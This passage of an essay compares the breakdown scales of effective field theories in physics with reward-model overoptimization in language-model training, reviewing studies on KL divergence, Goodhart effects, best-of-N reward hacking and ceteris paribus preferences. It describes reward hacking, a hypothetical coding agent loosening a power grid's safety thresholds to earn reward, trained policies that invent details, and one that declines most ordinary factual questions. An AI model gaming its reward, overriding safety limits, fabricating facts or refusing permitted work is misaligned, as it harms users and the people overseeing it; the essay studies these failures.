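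The test can only use orders that someone has calculated. If they all leave out the same important effect, they could agree with one another and still be wrong. Melendez and colleagues therefore also compared their error bars with a standard analysis of neutron-proton scattering experiments. On average, the bars covered the experimental values about as often as they should. This comparison is reassuring but not fully independent, because Epelbaum and his coauthors had fitted their theory to the same analysis.

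### The chiral theory and its cutoff

In the 2018 study, the chiral theory's total cross section and its cross sections at particular angles both gave a breakdown scale of about 600 MeV. Quantities that depend on the particles' spin directions gave a higher value when pooled, although one of them alone gave about 600 MeV. If the breakdown scale is a property of the theory, all of these quantities should give the same value. The disagreement may come from treating related quantities as independent, so I read 600 MeV as a rough figure.

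The result also depends on the cutoff, a length R below which the calculation smooths out the force to get finite answers. Melendez and colleagues found regular corrections and a plausible scale with R at 0.8 or 0.9 femtometers (a femtometer is roughly the size of a proton). At 1.0 the inferred scale was questionable, and at 1.1 and 1.2 the corrections no longer fit the statistical model. Too much smoothing removes part of the pion exchange, and the fitted numbers compensate for this at other orders.

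This can make a theory's predictions appear to have converged when they have not. For a cutoff R of 1.2 femtometers and a neutron energy of 200 MeV, Furnstahl and colleagues list successive predicted cross sections of 17.2, 22.5, 25.0, 38.6 and 38.3 mb. After the third-order term, the corrections seemed to be shrinking, from 5.3 to 2.5 mb, and the 75% error bar was about 6 mb. The next correction was 13.6 mb. Epelbaum and colleagues had assumed a breakdown scale of 400 MeV for this cutoff, but most of the inferred breakdown scales were lower. Some were so low that the expansion parameter Q exceeded one at the energies studied, where the series could not converge.

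### The pionless theory

The pionless theory is a useful test of the method because physicists know that it leaves out pion exchange, so it should fail at momenta near the pion mass, where that exchange becomes important. *Quantifying the breakdown scale of pionless effective field theory* (Ekström and Platter, 2024) inferred the breakdown momentum from the theory's first two corrections to the neutron-proton cross section at three energies. The median was 1.4 pion masses, or 189 MeV, with a 68% interval of 0.96 to 1.69 pion masses. With only the first correction, the median was 1.1 pion masses.

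The estimated breakdown scale depends on the assumptions. The numerator of Q combines the momentum with a second low-energy scale, about 36 MeV, set by how slow neutrons and protons scatter. Ekström and Platter normally used a smooth version of the larger of the two. When they used the average instead, the median estimate fell to 1.0 pion mass, because the corrections constrain only the ratio Q and a smaller numerator therefore gives a smaller breakdown scale. Assuming somewhat smaller coefficients also lowered the median to 1.0.

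The momentum cutoff mattered less. With both corrections included, the median stayed at 1.4 pion masses for cutoffs above roughly 300 MeV and rose for lower ones. More seriously, the mathematics of pion exchange has a singularity at half the pion mass, so 1.4 looks somewhat high. Ekström and Platter call for calculations at higher orders. Still, the method gave roughly the right scale from the theory's own corrections, which were calculated without using the pion mass.

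### Probabilities above one

Some theories fail more visibly, by predicting something impossible. Probabilities can't exceed one, a requirement related to what physicists call unitarity. The terms of a truncated series grow with energy, so at some point the theory may predict a scattering probability above one. The calculation must then be wrong, even if nobody knows what is missing from it.

Cohen, Doss and Lu (2021), in *Unitarity Bounds on Effective Field Theories at the LHC*, studied how well this warning works. They used simplified theories in which the missing physics is known, so that they could compare the effective theory with the right answer. In one of them, two light particles collide, briefly form a heavy particle of mass M and turn into two other light particles. Write x for E²/M², where E is the energy of the collision. If one ignores the heavy particle's short lifetime, the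 strength of the scattering is proportional to

x / (1 − x) = x + x² + x³ + …

and the effective theory keeps only the first few terms on the right. For the interaction strength that the study uses, and for very light particles, the unitarity requirement is that the sum of those terms stay below 4π, or about 12.6.

With one term, the theory violates this requirement only when E reaches 3.5 times M. The limit falls to 1.8 times M with two terms and 1.4 times M with three. But the one-term theory is badly wrong at much lower energies. At 0.71 times M, where x is one half, it predicts a scattering amplitude half the correct size. Near M, it misses a sharp peak in the real scattering. So the one-term theory can be wrong over a fivefold range of energy without predicting an impossible probability.

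With a weaker interaction, the one-term theory violates unitarity at an even higher energy. If the interaction were ten times weaker, that energy would be 11 times M, but the theory's relative error at each energy would be the same. Cohen and colleagues therefore treat unitarity as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a valid theory.

The Large Hadron Collider collides protons, but the relevant energy is that of the quarks inside them, which varies from one collision to the next and is usually much lower. Cohen and colleagues averaged the unitarity condition over these energies, which raised the limit considerably. Some effective theories were useful even when M was below the energy of the proton collision, because most of the quark collisions stayed below M.

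In those cases, adding terms improved the prediction at first but later worsened it, because high powers of the energy eventually outweighed the rarity of energetic collisions. Anyone claiming that such a theory is valid therefore has to specify how many terms the theory includes. They also have to specify which collisions the claim covers, since the same theory can work for one experiment and fail for another that selects more energetic collisions.

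### Conditions for the method

These methods depend on five conditions, and finding a reward model's limits in the same way would require similar ones.

- A known expansion parameter. In a simulated example, Melendez and colleagues set the true Q to 0.5 and recovered 0.48 from the corrections. When they deliberately used 0.3 instead, the third-order coefficient came out almost five times too large, and their statistical checks flagged it. The same checks found problems in the chiral theory at low energies and for particles that scatter almost straight back. A wrong formula for Q is a likely cause in both cases, but the theory may also simply converge less regularly there.
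- Successive orders to compare. A single prediction says almost nothing about how fast a series converges. At the lowest order, with the least restrictive assumptions, the 95% error bars that Furnstahl and colleagues calculated were more than six times as wide as the 68% ones. By the second or third order, the choice of assumptions made little difference.
- Natural coefficients. One chiral coefficient, at fifth order and 50 MeV, came out at 3.5. Furnstahl and colleagues attribute it to the way the theory was fitted, while the 2018 study points to the region where momentum and pion mass are about equal. An outlier like this widens the error bars, and it is hard to tell from one number whether the theory or the choice of Q is at fault.
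- Separated scales. The pion mass keeps Q from falling below about 0.23 in the chiral theory, however slow the particles are. That is small enough for the corrections to shrink quickly. If the lightest relevant scale were close to the breakdown scale, Q would be near one at every energy and extra terms would hardly help.
- Experiments to check against. The pionless theory with both corrections matches measured cross sections well up to a momentum of about 100 MeV, and with one correction up to about 50 MeV. These comparisons could have contradicted the inferred scale, which no amount of agreement among the theory's own predictions could do.

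## Optimization pressure as a breakdown scale

A physicist who knows an effective theory's breakdown scale can judge from the momentum of a process how far to trust the theory's prediction. For reward models, the closest counterpart to momentum is the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the reference policy, which starts at zero and grows as optimization proceeds. In experiments, answer quality usually rises with KL divergence at first and then levels off or falls. The KL divergence at which this happens depends on the optimizer, the reward model and the amount of preference data, and researchers have so far located it only by scoring answers with a better judge.

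### Two curves with a peak

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements in 2022. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to compare answers, always labeling the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-N or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and scored the results with the gold model.

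The researchers found that the gold scores rise and fall according to one formula under best-of-N and another under reinforcement learning. The table gives both formulas and their consequences. In the table, d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain is the improvement over the reference policy, and α and β are fitted numbers that differ between methods and reward models.

| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
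|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | β × e^(α/β − 1) |
| KL at which the gain returns to zero | 4 times the peak's KL | about 7.4 times the peak's KL |

The curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-N, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). The gain returns to zero at d = α/β, where d is twice as large as at the peak and the KL divergence is four times as large. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at log d = α/β − 1. The gain returns to zero at log d = α/β, where d is e times as large as at the peak and the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times as large.

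If x is d divided by its value at the peak, a policy achieves a share x(2 − x) of the peak gain under best-of-N and x(1 − log x) under reinforcement learning, regardless of the two coefficients. At half the peak's KL divergence, these shares are 91% and 95%, and at twice the peak's KL, they are 83% and 92%. Both peaks are broad, so a rough estimate of the peak's location would let a developer keep most of the gain.

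The best-of-N formula, chosen from results up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then predicted the gold scores up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to d = 0, because its slope there is infinite.

With larger reward models, β fell smoothly, so the gold score peaked higher and at a larger KL divergence. A policy with 6 billion parameters started better than the smaller one and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. This suggests that the turning point depends mainly on the reward model, although a comparison of two policy sizes is weak evidence. Adding a KL penalty made training settle at a lower divergence but did not change the gold score at a given divergence, so it worked like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

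Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. The researchers therefore advise against using KL to compare different optimizers. The two methods looked more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning still reached a higher peak.

The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can behave quite differently. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the gold score fell and then recovered as N increased. With N = 10, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge," which had a gold score of 0.48. With N = 100 it was a description of a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34, and with N = 30,000 it was a description of a pothole, with 0.55. The gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, which is the riddle's usual answer, so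 its scores are imperfect too.

Gao and colleagues also worked out what their formula implies if developers retrain the reward model on fresh labels during reinforcement learning. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same, the gain increases by βd log k. The peak moves k times as far out, because each round can go as far as the original peak. These improvements can't continue indefinitely, and the researchers expect the formula to fail when the rounds become too short.

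### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Overoptimization is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues interpret their curves using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of four ways this can happen.

A regressional effect comes from noise. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. Each extra point of proxy score then brings, on average,

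variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

points of quality. If the noise has a third of the variance of quality, this is 0.75. The winning answers are worse than their scores suggest, but a higher score still always means better quality on average. Noise of this kind therefore can't explain a falling gold score. Gao and colleagues connect it with α, because it makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score from the start.

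An extremal effect occurs when optimization reaches answers unlike those in the training data, where score and quality are related differently. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model might keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. The researchers believe that this effect is mainly responsible for β and the decline. It is also the effect that most resembles the failure of an effective theory, because its error grows with distance from the training data, whereas regressional noise reduces the gain by the same fraction at every distance.

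In a causal Goodhart effect, a feature correlates with quality but does not cause it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative. This effect would look much like regressional noise in the fitted curves.

An adversarial effect requires a policy that actively manipulates the reward model. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their curves might break down for stronger ones. That is a good reason not to extrapolate the curves to current models, which are far more capable than the GPT-3 models in the study.

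### Later evidence for a turning point

The same rise and fall appears in methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three such methods, direct preference optimization, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven strengths of the KL penalty. In place of a gold score, they used the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to the ones in the dataset.

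With weak penalties, most policies reached their best win rate within the first quarter of the training data and then got worse as their KL divergence grew. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest one trained with IPO hardly deteriorated. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimization. The smaller models' implicit rewards tracked answer length more closely, which is consistent with weak models relying on simple features.

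Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit these win rates with half the error of a curve quadratic in KL. But a curve quadratic in d, the shape Gao and colleagues found for best-of-N, fit about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. These two curves differ in how quickly the gain vanishes after the peak, so Rafailov and colleagues' data support a turning point but don't establish what happens far beyond it.

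A plateau is also possible. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters using reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and used the average of two larger reward models as the gold score. The gold score leveled off and then fell by at most 0.10 standard deviations, while the proxy score continued to rise. By the end, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. The researchers attribute the plateau to the penalty, which limits how far the policy can move. Consistent with this, the gold score fell 0.067 standard deviations from its peak in an exploratory run with a weaker penalty, compared with at most 0.007 in runs with stronger penalties.

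When Wang and colleagues used best-of-64, more preference data reduced the share of the proxy gain without a matching gold gain. This share fell from 42% for reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000.

### A ceiling set by the preference data

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data too, but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simplified model. In this model, the true rewards of all possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and each answer has a probability p of being suitable for a given prompt. The dataset contains M comparisons, and whoever chooses the pairs knows nothing about the rewards. The reference policy also picks answers without regard to reward. If the optimized policy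 has an average KL divergence of at most K, its average gain over the reference policy is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Apart from constants, this is the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller. The proof treats the two limits separately.

The limit from K uses a general property of KL divergence. For any quantity f, the average of f under the new policy is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the reference policy. Let f be t times the reward's distance above its mean, where t is any positive number. The reference policy ignores rewards, so the bell curve gives an average of e^f of at most e^(t²σ²/2). It follows that

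t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t and setting t = √(2K)/σ, which minimizes the right side, gives a gain of at most σ√(2K). This matches the initial growth proportional to d that Gao and colleagues found for best-of-N.

M limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and provide no information about any others, so choosing an unjudged answer gains nothing on average. The best strategy is to choose the best suitable answer among those the annotators judged, and on average at most 2pM of these are suitable. The best of m draws from a normal distribution exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log m) on average. Counting the fallback to an unjudged answer as one more option limits the average gain to σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

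Aouad and colleagues also show that a well-chosen dataset can come close to this ceiling. The dataset contains a comparison of every pair among about √(2M) answers, which requires at most M comparisons and gives a complete ranking. The policy draws about e^K suitable answers from the ranked set and keeps the best. When K and M are large, its gain is within a factor of √2 of the ceiling. Noisy labels change the constants but not the rate of growth.

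Here the limit on useful KL divergence can be calculated in advance from the number of comparisons, M, as roughly log(2pM). With p = 1, 600 comparisons support about 7.1 nats and a gain of at most 3.8σ, while 300,000 support about 13.3 nats and at most 5.2σ. So 500 times as much data raises the limit on the gain by only 37%. Each doubling of the data adds about 0.7 nats to the divergence limit, which is the most that doubling N adds to the divergence of best-of-N.

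To test the formula, the researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They increased the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons by raising the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000, with 300 comparisons per prompt. They then had a fixed policy write 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they tried values of N up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold score.

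These peak scores grew very slowly with the amount of data, as the theory predicts. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation between ten training sizes, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The √(log M) fit explained at least 97% for every proxy with error-free labels, and between 94.7% and 96.3% for the two smaller proxies when noise changed about a third of the labels. Results were similar when best-of-N was replaced with the ideal policy under a KL penalty, approximated by reweighting the same 8,192 answers.

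It is less certain that the growth follows the square root of log M. Plain log M explained 99.0% for the smallest proxy with clean labels, and with noisy labels it fit that proxy slightly better than the square root. The two curves never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise over this range of M, so ten points can barely distinguish them. But with clean labels, the square root predicted significantly better for both larger proxies.

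The experiment also doesn't test the size of the bound, because each fit had a free slope and intercept and nobody measured p. At N = 8,192 the KL divergence is about 8.0 nats, which caps the gain at 4.0σ. If p were 1, this KL cap would be the lower of the two caps above about 1,500 comparisons, and the whole bound would rise by only 6% over the experiment. The results don't contradict the bound, because gains can keep growing while they remain below a flat bound. But the data would set the bound throughout the experiment only if p were below about 0.005.

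The gold standard was again a model, and the researchers did not train a policy. They sampled all the answers from the reference policy, but reinforcement learning can reach answers that the reference policy would almost never produce. The gold scores also deviated from a bell curve on all four prompts for which the paper shows their distribution.

The bound implies that true reward levels off under further optimization, so it limits how much a developer can gain but can't be used to predict when optimization becomes harmful. The proof that the ceiling is nearly achievable uses an ideal proxy, whose score for each answer is the average true reward given all the comparisons. With such a proxy, the expected true reward of the chosen answers equals their expected score, so raising one can't lower the other. A decline occurs only if a reward model doesn't correctly reflect its data and optimization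 then selects answers whose scores are too high.

### Estimating the turning point in best-of-N

A developer can calculate the best value of N from a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true scores. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call it the hacking threshold. Let q(u) be the average true quality of answers at position u in the proxy's ranking, which runs from 0 to 1. With the density for best-of-N, the average quality of the winners is the integral of q(u) × N·u^(N−1) from 0 to 1. Treating N as continuous and setting the derivative to zero gives

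∫ q(u) × (1 + N log u) × u^(N−1) du = 0

Their algorithm, HedgeTune, estimates q(u) from the sample and solves this equation for N.

Suppose q(u) = u − 0.5u²⁰. Quality rises with proxy score up to about the 89th percentile, then falls. The average of u^k under best-of-N is N/(N + k), so the average quality is N/(N + 1) − 0.5N/(N + 20). This is 0.48 for a single answer, peaks at 0.75 for N = 8 and falls to 0.51 for N = 1,000.

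Average true quality has at most one turning point as N grows if q(u) rises to a single maximum and then falls. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that extends this to any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too strong. If q(u) = u − u¹⁰ + 0.5u¹⁰⁰, the average peaks at about 0.53 near N = 3, falls to 0.31 near N = 55 and then rises toward 0.50. Without the condition on q(u), finding a peak at small N doesn't show what happens at large N.

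One test used 60,000 answers to a single prompt and a proxy that was wrong only for the 5% of answers it scored highest. Ordinary best-of-N always keeps the top-scoring answer, while a softer form of selection chooses at random and gives higher scores more weight. From about N = 50, the softer form achieved about 10% more true reward. A more realistic test used small proxies, trained on a gold reward model's preferences, to score 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. The best setting varied between proxies. When a proxy disagreed with the gold score throughout, it was best not to select by proxy score at all.

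Like a physicist's error plot, HedgeTune needs correct values in the region where the theory might fail. For a large N, it needs true scores for answers at the very top of the proxy's ranking, and a small random sample would rarely include such answers.

### Stopping before a decline

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that requires an upper bound on how far the proxy and the true reward disagree, but no true scores during training. The paper studies small environments with finite numbers of situations and actions. It describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. A policy's expected reward is the sum of each frequency times the corresponding reward. Each reward function therefore points in one direction in the space of frequencies, and the angle θ between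 two directions measures how much the reward functions disagree.

Moving straight in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward as long as θ, the angle between the two rewards' directions, is below 90 degrees. But the possible frequencies are limited, so training soon reaches an edge of the allowed region. It must then follow the edge, at some angle φ to the proxy's direction. The angle between this path and the true reward's direction can be as large as φ + θ, and if it exceeds 90 degrees, the true reward falls.

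The proxy's gain per unit of distance is proportional to cos φ, and φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees exactly when cos φ is less than sin θ. So the rule is to stop training once this gain falls below sin θ times its maximum. If θ is at most 30 degrees, training stops when the gain falls to half its maximum, and if θ is at most 10 degrees, training can continue until the gain falls to about 17% of its maximum.

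In experiments on grids, random environments and trees, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The rule prevented all of these declines, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It lost this much because it is designed to prevent a decline for every true reward within the angle θ, and most of those rewards would have continued to rise.

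If the real angle is larger than the assumed bound, the guarantee fails. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data or from expert judgments of the true reward. This would be hard for a language model, because the possible situations include every text it might have written so far. Their rule requires a reliable bound on the reward model's error instead of the location of the turning point, and that bound may be just as difficult to find.

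*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a more general argument for limiting optimization. It considers an agent that knows its environment and maximizes a fixed proxy reward based on outcomes. In one example, a coding agent maintains an energy grid's software and earns reward for preventing outages. Many outages are protective shutdowns, so a capable agent could earn reward by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger them, which would risk a much larger blackout. An agent acting at random would be unlikely to get such a change accepted.

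They use two baselines. An agent that chooses its behavior without any information is useless but mostly harmless, while a very capable agent with an arbitrary objective is likely to do great damage. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two. Their first theorem says that to avoid this, the proxy must contain at least

D / a

bits of information about the true reward. Here a is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one specific outcome, averaged over the possible environments. D is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no distributions, one with its probability of "yes" at the threshold and the other with a probability close to the average reward from an arbitrary objective. If these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If a is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, and one comparison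 label provides at most one.

The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning one outcome's reward reveals nothing about another's. But reward models do generalize. For example, Aouad and colleagues' proxies improved the answers to prompts outside their training data. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with the same reward, where a is now the chance of reaching a group. Their argument that this chance stays tiny assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. A capable agent could probably reach some member of a broad group in almost any environment, and much less information would then be required.

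Their other main result, Goldilocks' Law, is more directly relevant to a breakdown scale. There is a proxy and a positive level of optimization pressure with which the agent does better than the uninformed baseline, no matter how few bits of information the designer can provide. This only requires that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. Constraining an agent's capability can therefore avert catastrophe and still leave it useful. But the theorem doesn't show how to find a suitable level, and it measures KL from uninformed policies. A trained language model already has a great deal of information, so the result doesn't give a safe divergence from a reference policy.

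### KL divergence compared with momentum

An effective theory's breakdown scale is useful because five conditions hold, and reward models meet some of them better than others. The first condition is a known expansion parameter. A given momentum means the same thing in every experiment, but 5 nats of KL divergence can be mild optimization with reinforcement learning and strong selection with best-of-N. Gao and colleagues also chose their formulas by trying several, whereas physicists derive the powers of momentum from the theory.

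KL divergence measures how much a policy has changed, regardless of whether the change matters. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's answers have a certain feature, and a new policy gives only those answers, in their original proportions. Its divergence from the reference policy is log 100, or 4.6 nats, whether the feature is a friendly greeting or a dangerous medical recommendation. A small divergence also offers little protection against rare disasters. A policy can raise the probability of a terrible answer from one in a million to one in a hundred with a divergence of as little as 0.08 nats.

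The divergence usually reported is also an average over prompts. A policy with an average divergence of 5 nats may have changed moderately on every prompt, or by 50 nats on a tenth of the prompts and not at all on the rest.

Unlike an effective theory, which has successive orders, a reward model produces a single score and has no next term to calculate. Training it on more data changes α and β but doesn't add a term, and every estimate of them has required gold scores. Disagreement between several reward models is the nearest substitute for a next term, but the models can share an error.

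Reward models also have no counterpart to natural coefficients, because nothing limits the size of their rare errors. A smooth curve fitted at low divergence does not reveal these errors.

The fourth condition is a separation between the scale of ordinary use and the scale of failure. Wang and colleagues' experiment shows that a reward model can badly violate this condition. They asked their policies about studies, laws and companies that don't exist. Even before reinforcement learning, at zero KL divergence, the two starting policies invented details in 83% and 95% of answers. Training against a reward model based on Qwen raised these rates to between 97% and 100%. Training against one based on Llama reduced them to 17% and 30%, but the resulting policies left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead.

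Neither reward model checked facts. The Qwen model gave higher scores to confident details, and the Llama model to displays of diligence. The runs used the same KL penalty and number of training steps but did not necessarily end at the same divergence, so they don't isolate the effect of divergence. They show that the kind of failure depends on what the reward model overrates, which can't be determined from the distance from the reference policy.

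Reward models come closest to physics on the fifth condition, that experiments can contradict the predicted scale. Gao and colleagues tested their forecast for N = 60,000, and it held. But they checked it against another reward model's scores, and it covered only one optimizer and one distribution of prompts. A developer can therefore reuse a measured turning point only for runs with the same reward model, optimizer, starting policy and kinds of prompts.

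## Preferences that hold other things being equal

KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved, but not which features of its answers have changed. In preference logic, which studies how people reason about what is better, a speaker can limit a claim about features by saying which other things must stay equal. *Pairwise Combinative Preferences* (Hansson, 2009) gives the example of a couple choosing a table for their living room. When one of them says that a round table is better than a square one, they mean that it is better than a square table of about the same height, wood, finish and price. A cheap, solid square table can still be a better buy than an expensive, wobbly round one. Philosophers call a preference limited in this way a ceteris paribus preference, Latin for "other things being equal."

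Ignoring the condition "other things being equal" can reverse a conclusion about what someone prefers. Girard and Triplett (2016), in *Ceteris paribus logic in counterfactual reasoning*, describe someone who prefers a raincoat to an umbrella if the footwear is the same, but would rather have an umbrella and boots than a raincoat and no boots. Anyone who saw only that second choice might wrongly conclude that the person prefers umbrellas to raincoats.

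*Everything else being equal* (Van Benthem, Girard and Roy, 2009) points out that "other things being equal" is easy to confuse with "other things being normal." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) gives the example of a man who prefers red wine to white, but not if the red is poisoned and the white isn't. The "equal" reading excludes the poisoned case because the two wines differ in more than color, while the "normal" reading excludes it because wine normally isn't poisoned. Reward model training usually meets only the "normal" condition, since annotators see ordinary answers but nobody makes sure that the two answers in a pair differ in only one feature.

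### Preferential independence and CP-nets

Write X for one feature and Y for all the others. X is preferentially independent of Y if, for any two values x₁ and x₂ of X and any two settings y₁ and y₂ of the rest,

x₁y₁ ≿ x₂y₁ exactly when x₁y₂ ≿ x₂y₂

where ≿ means "is at least as good as." The choice between raincoat and umbrella is preferentially independent of footwear, since the raincoat wins with boots and without them. Boots can outweigh the raincoat, but they don't change which of the two garments is better.

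Other preferences do depend on the context. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, developed conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, to record such preferences compactly. For each feature, a person names its parents, which are the other features that can affect the preference over its values. The person then ranks the feature's values for every combination of the parents' values. Let u be one setting of the parents and y a setting of all the remaining features. The statement "given u, x is better than x′" is true of a person's ranking if

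yxu ≻ yx′u for every y

where ≻ means "is strictly better than." The parents stay at u, the other features can take any values as long as both outcomes share them, and only X changes.

In one of their examples, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, whatever the wine. The diner prefers white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup, so soup is the parent of wine. These three statements rank all four dinners:

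fish and white ≻ fish and red ≻ vegetable and red ≻ vegetable and white

Each step in the chain changes one feature. The middle step follows from the preference for fish soup, with the wine held at red, so fish soup with the wrong wine beats vegetable soup with the right one, although nobody asked the diner to compare those two dinners. Boutilier and colleagues call this somewhat surprising. A person who accepts "whatever the wine" too casually can end up committed to a ranking they would reject if they saw it.

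When neither feature is a parent of the other, the statements determine less of the ranking. Suppose someone prefers, other things being equal, accurate answers to inaccurate ones and polite answers to rude ones. An accurate, polite answer is then the best and an inaccurate, rude one the worst. But the two statements don't determine whether an accurate, rude answer is better than an inaccurate, polite one. As Boutilier and colleagues note, ceteris paribus statements don't specify such trade-offs.

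### One statement and one comparison

A ceteris paribus statement ranks many more pairs of answers than a labeled comparison, which ranks only one. If we describe answers to a prompt by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the answer is accurate, long, polite or written as a list, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible descriptions and 523,776 pairs of different ones. The statement "accurate is better than inaccurate, other things being equal" ranks one pair for each setting of the other nine features, or 2⁹ = 512 pairs. If the preference depends on one parent feature, each line of its table ranks 256 pairs.

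An annotator's choice between two answers is evidence about only that pair, and the two answers usually differ in more than one feature. Two descriptions picked at random differ in five features on average, and only about one pair in a hundred differs in exactly one.

*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of answers to clinical cases, illustrates the problem. The answers that won pairwise comparisons were systematically longer than those that lost, but often no better on the criteria that matter for safety. When the researchers split the cases into those with shorter and longer descriptions, answers with higher Bradley-Terry scores tended to do worse on the safety criteria in both groups. The split holds the length of the case description roughly constant, but the answers can still differ in many other ways, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of answer length.

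*What is ceteris paribus preference?* (1996), Hansson's formal treatment, starts from preferences over complete alternatives and derives general statements of preference from them. Reward modeling also derives general tendencies from preferences over whole answers, but it uses only a tiny fraction of the possible answers. Generalizing from a few mixed comparisons to all 512 pairs requires an assumption about the pairs that were not compared.

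Even a full set of statements would leave most pairs unranked. Suppose people have stated one unconditional preference for each of the ten features. These statements imply that answer A is better than answer B only if A has the better value of every feature in which the two differ. Each feature can then have the better value in both answers, the worse value in both, or the better value in A alone, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. In 1,024 of these, an answer is compared with itself. The remaining 58,025 are 11% of all pairs of different answers, and the other 89% involve a trade-off between features.

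### How a score drops the clause

A reward model gives every answer a score, so it ranks all 523,776 pairs of answers except ties. Some of these rankings have no support in the annotators' choices, and the scores don't show which.

Suppose annotators compare accurate answers of 100 to 300 words and choose a 300-word answer over a 100-word one 88% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this is a score difference of 2. In other comparisons, both answers have 200 words, and annotators choose the accurate one over the inaccurate one 95% of the time, a difference of 3. A reward model that adds contributions from length and accuracy could fit these data with one point for every 100 words and three points for accuracy.

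That model also scores answers unlike any in the comparisons. It gives an accurate 1,300-word answer ten points more than an accurate 300-word answer, which means it predicts that people would almost certainly choose the longer one. It gives an inaccurate 700-word answer one point more than the accurate 300-word answer, and predicts that people would choose the inaccurate one 73% of the time. The annotators' choices support neither prediction, because they showed a preference for longer answers only among accurate answers of moderate length. The fitted score rises with length for all answers.

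People might even prefer the shorter answer when both are inaccurate, since a long inaccurate answer can contain more false claims. Their preferences would then have the same structure as those over soup and wine, with accuracy as the parent of length. A CP-net needs two lines for this, one for accurate answers and one for inaccurate ones. An additive score can't represent it, because the weight on length would need to be positive in the first case and negative in the second.

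A single number can represent these preferences exactly, so using one isn't the fault. For example, an accurate long answer could score 3, an accurate short one 2, an inaccurate short one 1 and an inaccurate long one 0. A neural network can learn this pattern, but it needs comparisons between inaccurate answers of different lengths. Without them, several different scores for those answers would fit the training data equally well, and the scores the network gives depend on its starting weights and how it generalizes.

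### Writing the clause back in

A domain statement can restore the clause by listing, for each relevant feature, how it varied in the training pairs. Someone who wants to claim that a reward model handles length correctly might produce a list like this:

| Feature | In the training pairs | What a claim about length can cover |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Differed within pairs, from 100 to 300 words | Answers of 100 to 300 words |
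| Accuracy | Both answers always accurate | Accurate answers only |
| Tone | Same within each pair, but friendly in some pairs and formal in others | Both tones |
| Language | Always English | English only |
| Number of examples | Rose with length | Length and examples together, not length alone |

Accuracy and tone are both equal within each pair, but the pairs test the preference for length in two tones and at only one level of accuracy. They therefore cannot show whether the preference holds at other levels of accuracy. In a CP-net, accuracy would be a parent of length, with only one row of length's preference table filled in. The number of examples in a response is a different problem, because no amount of data of this kind could separate its effect from the effect of length.

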